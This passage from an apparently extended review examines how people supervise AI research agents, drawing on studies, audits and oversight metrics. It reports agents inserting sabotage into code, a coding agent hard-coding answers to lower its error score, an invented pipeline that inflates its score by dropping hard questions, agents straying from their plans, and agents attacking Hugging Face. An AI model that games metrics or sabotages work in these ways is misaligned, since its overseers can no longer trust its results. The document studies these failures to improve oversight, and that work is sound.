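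Supervisors may accept an agent's harmful work even after being warned about it. In an experiment that Long and colleagues summarise, 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted in their code. Even when a monitor warned them explicitly, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they had not dwelt on the warning.

### Shortcuts in place of understanding

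For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Most were experienced programmers, and twelve worked for the same large technology company. The developers put effort into preparing an agent's instructions and reviewing its output, but rarely watched it work. This may have been sensible, because they usually gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

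Reviewing was hard because they had not written the code themselves. One developer wanted to make a change as small as a font size and spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the agent's code first. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that made reviewing manageable:

- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work;
- treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct;
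- skimming the output and explanations for signs of trouble;
- trusting the agent in areas the developer did not know well.

Tests are often a good shortcut, since a failed test shows a developer where to look. But a passing test covers only what its author thought to check, and agents sometimes write the tests too. The overnight pipeline could pass a test that its averages match the finished runs, even though the comparison is unfair because six runs never finished. One developer argued that people could ignore the code altogether if they guaranteed that the tests captured every requirement. That would be hard to guarantee. Ignoring the code would also leave nobody who understood it when an unexpected problem arose, which is why another developer insisted on reading and approving every line.

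Reading every line does not guarantee understanding. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing all the code and deciding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and trusted the result more when the agents agreed, but agents with similar training could make the same mistake.

The interviews are good evidence that developers use these shortcuts, but not of how often the shortcuts let errors through or how well the developers understood the code they approved. Comprehension audits, which ask people to explain the work, would give more direct evidence of understanding.

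Organisations can also be slow to understand what their agents have done. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, from August 2026, and press coverage give these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | The attack takes place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were likely responsible |

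OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim's disclosure. The dates do not show when anyone at either company first noticed something odd, so they can't be used to tell a delay in perception from a delay in comprehension.

### Judging research that agents have finished

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the case closest to the overnight pipeline in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' original authors to review the results as if for a leading conference. One question was whether changing a language model's weights could control its personality. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

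The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate allowance for experiments. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing problems and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, and the agents did the rest of the engineering. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewers objected mainly to which experiments the agents chose and what they concluded. Both agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals and concluded that no such method could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Working code and reproducible results were therefore poor evidence that the agents had answered the question.

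The original authors were unusually well placed to see this because they had spent months on the same questions. They were also confident in their verdicts, at 4 and 5 out of 5. But they knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Two papers are too few to estimate how reliably such experts judge agents' research, and few employers could provide such a reviewer every day.

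AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults. The agents' own review system never recommended acceptance, but it listed the most serious objections among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Kirgis and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper, since neither paper was good enough to test this.

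The rejections reflect what agents could do at the time, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. Even if newer agents avoid these particular failures, their work may still be hard to judge, because a better agent could make subtler mistakes.

### Plans as predictions

Many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied relied heavily on an agent's plan when they reviewed its work. One looked at the plan and the final result and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between." This is only indirect evidence about projection, because the developers used the plan to infer what the agent had already done. But someone who trusts a plan as a record of past work will probably also trust it as a forecast.

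Other developers in the same study gave reasons for doubt. One had seen agents forget an important technical decision and make a different one hours later. Another said that after thirty minutes or an hour, an agent might start doing things nobody had asked for.

The research agents also departed from their plans. The agent studying personality budgeted 42 hours for exploration and intended to compare three methods. After getting some positive results from the first, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent committed to its main finding about 40 hours earlier than planned. A supervisor who relied only on either plan would have expected at least another day of open-ended exploration. Two runs are too few to show how often plans fail, and plans for small coding tasks may be much more reliable.

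Experience with one agent may not help a supervisor predict what another will do. Both Claude runs ended with less than half of the model budget spent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up the same budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. A supervisor who expected it to underspend because the first two runs had would have been wrong.

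Before the main runs, Kirgis and colleagues also surveyed twelve collaborators, who knew how the agents would work but not which questions they would study.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Would the reviewers give at least a weak acceptance? | 30% (median) | No |
| Would the agents find anything of interest to the reviewers? | 60% (median) | Yes, minor findings |
| Would the agents take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid? | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
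| Would they get stuck on errors they could not resolve? | 9 of 11 said yes | Almost never |
| Would the papers have obvious formatting faults? | 7 of 11 said yes | Yes, both broke the page limit |

The forecasts of 30% and 60% give Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.16, both better than the score for a constant forecast of 50%. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the forecasts are group medians for two similar runs. The collaborators' pessimism about engineering is more informative, because people who worked on AI research, evaluation and policy misjudged what would be easy for the agents.

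These were forecasts about agents in general, made before the work began, so they don't show whether someone who followed a run could have foreseen its course. In the project on tabular data, the agent had rejected all six of its approaches within the first fourteen hours. An investigator could stop the record there and ask a supervisor to predict whether the agent will look for a new approach or write up a negative result. The reviewers' verdicts on the finished papers don't show whether a supervisor could have made such a prediction, because a person might recognise a bad paper on the sixth day without having foreseen it on the first.

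### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents gradually erodes the abilities that oversight requires. The argument starts from the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less its operator practises, and the less prepared she is when she has to step in. Agents make this worse by producing more material than anyone can review and repeatedly asking for approval, so people stop paying close attention. This loss of practice and attention leads to the out-of-the-loop problem.

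Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI models on people's responses, so if tired supervisors approve poor work, training on those approvals could lead later models to produce more of it.

The paper claims that people find it hard to oversee agents and that they get worse at it the longer they do it. These claims need different evidence. The studies of missed errors and shortcuts support the first fairly well, but the evidence for the second is mostly indirect.

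| Evidence the paper cites | People involved | Bearing on whether overseers get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Research on earlier automation | Operators of other kinds of machine | An analogy, though a well-studied one |
| Weaker brain connectivity during essay writing | People writing with language models | Concerns using AI, not overseeing agents |
| Preference for flattering models | Chatbot users | Shows a source of bias, not a loss of skill |
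| Complaints that the work is stultifying | Developers overseeing agents | Direct evidence of boredom |
| The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues | 17 developers overseeing agents | Direct evidence of shortcuts, but not of change over time |

The interviews come closest to a direct test, but the researchers interviewed each developer only once. Passi co-authored both papers, so the interviews are not independent support. A direct test would measure how well the same people detect agents' errors before and after several months of supervising agents, and compare those people with colleagues who kept doing the work by hand.

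Such a test might find gains as well as losses. One interviewed developer described learning what the agent gets wrong and what it almost always gets right. Participants in the first Microsoft study expected to learn with more time where to concentrate their checks. A supervisor could lose some of her research skill while improving her mental model of the pipeline. She might then predict its routine behaviour better but be less able to recognise an unfamiliar mistake.

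Mitchell and colleagues define situation awareness as perception and comprehension. They leave out projection, although they expect overseers to foresee the consequences of an agent's actions. Their proposed remedies include rotating staff, making people pause at important decisions, and designing interfaces that help them regain awareness.

### What new displays improved

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues developed their checklist into a full display. It marked each requirement of a task as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the detailed record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

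| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to detect a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when detecting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Average confidence when missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People missed the same number of errors with the new display as with the old one. They were slightly more accurate with the new display because they accepted two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the old one. They also became more confident, especially about the errors they missed, so a supervisor's confidence would have been a misleading guide to which wrong answers she had caught.

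The study was too small to be conclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94 standard deviations, so a worthwhile improvement is still possible. The interval for speed in detecting errors is also consistent with no effect. The interval for confidence in missed errors only just excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88), and the calculation treats several answers from one person as independent.

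The new display also repeated the agent's mistakes. If the record wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the researchers gave that requirement a green tick. This was realistic, since software that relied on the agent's account would do the same.

Long and colleagues tested a dashboard that organised tasks, summarised each agent's progress and flagged agents that needed attention. Sixteen developers completed short coding tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, they finished tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest. They also rated their situation awareness higher, but did not report significantly more control or success in redirecting agents. The productivity gain is encouraging, but the evidence for better awareness is weaker because it rests on self-ratings.

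*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) scored people's answers against the facts. Eight participants studied records of agents doing two research tasks (training an image classifier and improving a language model's instructions for medical questions). Both the new display and the older one stayed visible while people answered, much as in SPAM. People took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right with the new display, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the older one. One person scored only 50% with the older display, and without that score the older display's average would have been about 84%.

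This is the best evidence that a display can improve what supervisors know about an agent's work, but it mainly concerns finding facts. The quiz covered things like how the agent spent its time and which files it produced, and participants could tell from the questions where to look. A supervisor at work would first have to realise that she needed the information.

AgentGUI also has an automatic manager that checks an agent's work and sends it back if something is missing. In a separate experiment, one check raised the share of tasks that a small model completed from 44% to 78%. A task counted as complete if the required files existed, even if their contents were wrong. A supervisor could read the manager's report, but she would no longer need to notice missing files herself.

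In *Project Progress Desk*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a display they built for their own laboratory, which is probably the closest to what the researcher needs each morning. About 30 people there use it, partly to review overnight work, but the team has not yet run a controlled test. Each project has a weighted checklist, and a progress bar advances when an agent reports a result with supporting files. For example, if baseline experiments make up 30% of a project, finishing six of thirty baseline runs adds six percentage points.

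Such a display could show the researcher that 34 of the overnight pipeline's 40 runs had finished and draw her attention to the other six. She would still have to work out what the missing runs meant for the comparison and the pipeline's next night.

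## What the supervisor of an automated research pipeline needs to know

After reading the morning's progress display, the researcher can let the pipeline continue, redirect it, stop it, or accept one of its results. Goal-directed task analysis, which works back from decisions to the knowledge they require, suggests what she needs to know for each decision.

### What each decision requires

| Decision | What she must perceive | What she must comprehend | What she must project |
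|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Finished, failed and stopped runs; money and computing time spent | Why the pipeline chose this branch; whether failures distort its comparisons | Tonight's experiments and their cost; what would make the pipeline change course |
| Redirect | Branches it tried, dropped or never started; changes to code, data or metric | Whether the metric still measures her goal | Where the search will drift if she leaves it alone; how the pipeline will respond to a new instruction |
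| Stop | Actions outside its brief; files it deleted or overwrote | Whether a fault affects one run or all of them | What will become hard to reverse before she next looks; what stopping would lose |
| Accept a result | How many attempts lie behind it; which runs it leaves out | Whether the comparison was fair; which other results rest on it | Whether it would hold on new data; which experiments will build on it |

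This table is based on reasoning about one invented pipeline and on problems that researchers have found in agents' work, and it has not been validated. Interviews with people who supervise such pipelines would probably add some items and remove others.

*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) sorts the contents of a report this way. It argues that a complete handover report has to convey the facts, what they mean for the task, and where they are likely to lead. For example, whoever takes over should learn that a door is locked, that this blocks the current goal, and that they will soon need a key.

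The table includes "continue" because the pipeline keeps running when the supervisor does nothing. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, tells its agents to log each experiment and keep looping until a human steps in.

The logs should contain most of the information in the perception column. They may not show why the pipeline chose a branch, and the pipeline's own explanation could mislead the researcher. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) warns that an agent's output can hide a deep difference between its interpretation of the task and the person's. For example, the researcher may want a model that answers new questions well, while the pipeline works towards a higher score on one test.

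The more results depend on a mistake, the more work it takes to correct. If the supervisor wrongly accepts a result on Monday morning and discovers the error on Friday morning, four nights of experiments, or 160 runs, may have to be repeated.

### A score that rises every night

Suppose the pipeline now judges its filters by testing each night's best model on 1,000 questions, half easy and half hard. The model gets 80% of the easy ones right and 40% of the hard ones, and does not improve during the week. To save computing time, the pipeline shortens the time limit for each answer. It leaves unanswered questions out of the score, just as it leaves stopped runs out of its averages. Hard questions take longest, so they drop out of the score, which rises. The pipeline keeps any change that raises the score, so it shortens the limit again the next night.

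| Night | Hard questions in the score | Reported score | Right answers out of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 500 | 60.0% | 600 |
| Tuesday | 400 | 62.2% | 560 |
| Wednesday | 300 | 65.0% | 520 |
| Thursday | 200 | 68.6% | 480 |

On Friday morning, a supervisor with only perception would correctly say that the score has risen every night, that last night's score covers 700 questions, and that the time limit is shorter than on Monday. She would probably let the pipeline continue and might accept 68.6% as its best result so far.

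A supervisor who also comprehended the situation would know that the score is rising because the hard questions are disappearing, that the model now answers fewer questions correctly than on Monday, and that the pipeline has been comparing filters on different tests. She would reject the result, but she might see the problem as a fault in past reports and wait until next week to fix it.

With projection as well, she would predict that the pipeline will shorten the limit again tonight and report about 73%, and that by Saturday night it will report 80% on a test with no hard questions left. She would also expect it to use the winning filter on Monday to prepare data for a large and expensive training run. She would therefore redirect it today by using a fixed list of questions and counting unanswered ones as wrong.

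She could check her diagnosis by running Monday's model on Thursday's test with Thursday's time limit. That model would also score 68.6%, so the whole 8.6-point gain came from the change in the test.

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues left two coding agents alone to write a program that uses a noisy transcript to identify which verses of the Quran a person has recited. Each agent did three runs and kept only changes that lowered an error score. OpenAI's Codex reached an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Anthropic's Claude Code. But Codex did this largely by memorising answers, and its final programs each had between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude Code's had none.

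The logs recorded the time, code version and score of every experiment, and whether the agent kept the change. A supervisor who read only the scores would have seen steady progress and missed the evidence of memorising, which was in the code.

Askarbekuly and colleagues then repeated the study with a hidden set of test recordings and three other changes, and the memorising stopped, though they can't tell which change was responsible. On the hidden recordings, Codex's new programs made fewer errors than Claude Code's in finding and separating verses (0.085 against 0.121). A supervisor who had dismissed Codex's whole approach because of the memorising would also have been wrong, so comprehension here includes knowing how much of a gain is real.

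Agents can also set themselves an easy task from the start. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build difficult benchmarks for other AI agents. Without human direction, it built one on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100. When people gave the agent detailed directions and a list of sources, Opus 5 scored 65.9 on one resulting benchmark and 84.4 on another. This suggests that human direction still helped, but the comparison includes only one undirected run, and the benchmarks covered different subjects.

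### Six probes for a research supervisor

An investigator could question the researcher on Friday, after her morning review and before the pipeline starts its next runs. The table gives two probes for each level.

| Level | Probe | Correct answer | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many questions does last night's score cover? | 700 | Right if within 50 |
| Perception | Which test setting has the pipeline changed since Monday, and in which direction? | The time limit, which is shorter | One point for the setting and one for the direction |
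| Comprehension | If unanswered questions counted as wrong, would the score have risen or fallen since Monday? | Fallen, from 60% to 48% | Right if she says "fallen" and gives the reason |
| Comprehension | Which of these five results would be in doubt if last night's score were invalid? | The three that used it | Share of the three she names, minus share of the other two she names |
| Projection | How likely is the pipeline to shorten, keep or lengthen the time limit tonight, or do something else? | Whatever it does | Brier score, compared with an informed outsider's |
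| Projection | If nobody steps in, how many hard questions will count after two more nights? | None, if the pattern continues | Right if within 50 of what a copy of the pipeline does |

Someone who named two of the three dependent results and one of the other two would score 2/3 − 1/2, or about 0.17. Naming all five would score zero, so doubting every result would not earn a good score.

The investigator should hide the displays from the supervisor during the perception probes but let her consult the logs for the rest. The projection probes should come first, because the probe about unanswered questions nearly reveals the problem, and a supervisor who heard it early could work out what would happen tonight.

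Running a copy for two nights would take another eighty runs. Letting the pipeline choose its next experiments and then pausing it before they start would take fewer, but would answer only the question about tonight.

The main difficulty in scoring the supervisor's answers, as in a live security operations centre, is knowing which are correct, because nobody may have noticed that the test has drifted. An investigator could get round this by introducing a known drift into a copy of the pipeline and checking whether the supervisor's answers show that they are aware of it.

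### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a more formal way to question supervisors. Independent auditors embedded in AI companies would examine the people responsible for a piece of research, much as a thesis committee examines a doctoral student. The research could be a single experiment or a change to a training method that took hundreds of agent runs.

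The auditors choose a piece of work, partly at random and partly by signs of risk, and study its code, results and decision records without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps ninety minutes, in which the contributors have to explain their work without using AI to produce the answers. The contributors need a deep understanding of the work's design, code and process, and good familiarity with its findings. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows.

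A team can pass, pass conditionally or fail. A failure pauses development and any dependent release until the team shows that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything.

One of Bodkin and colleagues' two worked cases closely resembles the overnight pipeline. A team has built a system that runs experiments, combines several measures into a score and promotes the best model. The team's leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the leader says the system would leave it out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see where, and a colleague finds that the system instead fills in each missing measure with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore win on measures it never produced, and nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, although colleagues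 had reviewed every code change and the code had passed its tests.

The case is a good argument for follow-up questions, but it is fictional. An AI model drafted it and the researchers edited it, so it illustrates how an audit should work but isn't evidence that real audits would find such gaps. Nobody has yet tried such an audit at an AI company.

In the other case, an engineer reruns a test after an odd result and reports only the second run. The engineer can't justify leaving out the first run but can explain what happened, and passes because the proposed rules don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension. This is fair to staff, but it makes the audit's definition of comprehension narrower than Endsley's, which includes understanding what the facts mean for one's goals. A team that knew the hard questions were disappearing and thought this was harmless might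 pass.

The audits also mainly cover finished work, so they provide little evidence about projection. Auditors could ask the team to predict the pipeline's next few choices, then compare those predictions with what the pipeline did.

Bodkin and colleagues support their case with data from 2,135 public code repositories. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the original rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. They say this suggests reduced attention. However, regular contributors were submitting about 2.8 times as much code by then. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 36% anyway. The two figures cover different groups of people, so the match may be a coincidence. But reviewers may be working as hard as before and have more to read,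 in which case each line would still get less scrutiny.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues look at the same problem across a whole company. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They treat oversight capacity, meaning the expertise, staff and tools available, as separate from the oversight needed and the oversight given, because a company can have excellent reviewers and not use them. If the researcher's pipeline grew from 40 runs a night to 400 while she still studied 20 of them closely, the gap would probably widen, though it might not if the pipeline also made far fewer mistakes.

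The gap's two parts have no common unit, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Chan and colleagues instead propose fourteen metrics for tracking automation, progress and oversight, and recommend using them together. Five of these are directly relevant to a research supervisor.

| Metric | What it could show about the pipeline | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming of oversight | How often checks catch an agent told to sabotage an experiment | Drift that nobody intended |
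| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether the pipeline recommended the large training run | Whether the person who approved it understood why |
| Researchers' use of time | Hours spent reviewing agents' work | What they learned from it |
| Retrospectives on defects | How many faulty results got through each kind of review, and for how long | Faults that nobody has found |
| Permission lists | Which actions the pipeline can take without approval | Whether approval means anything |

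The retrospectives come closest to measuring the gap, since they would show whether fewer faults get past closer review. Chan and colleagues rate them as hard to carry out, partly because experts can disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper. The results also arrive late, since the drop in the number of hard questions would appear in the statistics only after someone had noticed it, perhaps well after the large training run.

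Permission lists would be the most immediately useful to the researcher. If the pipeline needed her approval to change the test's time limit, she would hear about the change before it affected a score. But none of the fourteen metrics measures what a supervisor understands about a particular piece of work or what she expects to happen next, so a company could track all of them and still not know whether anyone could have predicted Saturday's score of 80%.

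### Treating human review as something to verify

A supervisor's approval may be weak evidence that a result is sound. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of systems that automate research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that human review is itself a stage whose reliability has to be established. They observe that a record of accepted and rejected results doesn't show whether the reviewer could tell good results from bad ones.

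Suppose two supervisors each review the same twenty results, two of which are faulty. One rejects the two faulty results, and the other rejects two sound ones. Both have a record of 18 accepted and 2 rejected. To tell which supervisor judged correctly, an employer would have to know which results were faulty, for example by planting some faulty ones.

Reviewers also need to see the work that produced a result. Ding and colleagues describe a study by Wang and Wang in which people guided a coding agent but saw only its output. The agent never completed a full task, because many internal faults could produce the same visible error. Its performance recovered when the feedback drew on the code. The rising score poses the same problem, since either a better model or an easier test could produce 68.6%.

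Of 24 systems that Ding and colleagues classified in their survey, 20 had released their code, but only 9 had released the random seeds or execution records outsiders need to reproduce a run. A second person who classified ten of the systems agreed with the first on released materials 90% of the time, but on other questions only 50–65% of the time. The shortage of execution records is therefore among the survey's firmer findings. It applies to published systems, though, and a supervisor inside a company may have much better records.

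The argument about human review does not depend on these counts and also applies to auditors. Bodkin and colleagues would count a trial as successful on this point if two auditors gave the same grade at least 90% of the time. But if nearly every team passes, auditors can reach that threshold by chance. Two auditors who each passed 95% of topics at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). A better trial would include some teams with gaps in understanding that the organisers already knew about.

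### Cost, cramming and shared knowledge

Audits take too long to run on a pipeline every day. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would need about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from the company's staff, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit.

Random sampling reduces the burden. If a share *f* of all work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one failure is

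1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If *f* is 10%, 22 audits have a 90% chance of including at least one failure. This assumes that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they missed half, the effective rate would be 5%, and they would need 45 audits, which would take about 2,000 hours of their time. Six probes might take ten minutes, although someone has to write new ones for each pipeline. It seems sensible to use probes often and save audits for work that would be hard to undo.

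Another objection is that supervisors could cram for an audit. To discourage this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unplanned follow-up questions and a promise that failure will not harm anyone's career. Cramming does little damage in one respect, because a supervisor who studies her pipeline the night before an audit will understand it better the next day. But auditors want to know what she understood when she approved the work, and they could think she already knew then what she learned only the night before the audit.

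Projection probes, which ask what the pipeline will do next, are harder to cram for because the answers don't exist yet. To do well, the supervisor would have to learn how the pipeline makes its choices, which is what her employer wants her to know. She could still cheat by reading the pipeline's plan or steering it towards her prediction, unless investigators hide the plan and keep her from intervening. They should also keep her scores out of her performance review, or she may come to prefer a dull pipeline that is easy to predict.

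The hardest objection is that a team may know things that none of its members knows alone. Bodkin and colleagues accept this and require only that at least one contributor can answer each important question. This standard is realistic for large projects and makes it less likely that one person takes the blame for everyone's ignorance. But suppose one engineer knows that the pipeline shortened the time limit, and another knows that hard questions take longest. Each can answer questions about her own part, but neither has realised that the score is misleading. The medical student who noticed a patient's neck pain and said nothing was in a similar position.

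Auditors could put the same questions to each member separately, then to the whole team. If the team does much better together, its members have knowledge they have not shared. The person with the authority to stop the pipeline should also answer the projection probes alone, because she may have to decide before the team can meet.
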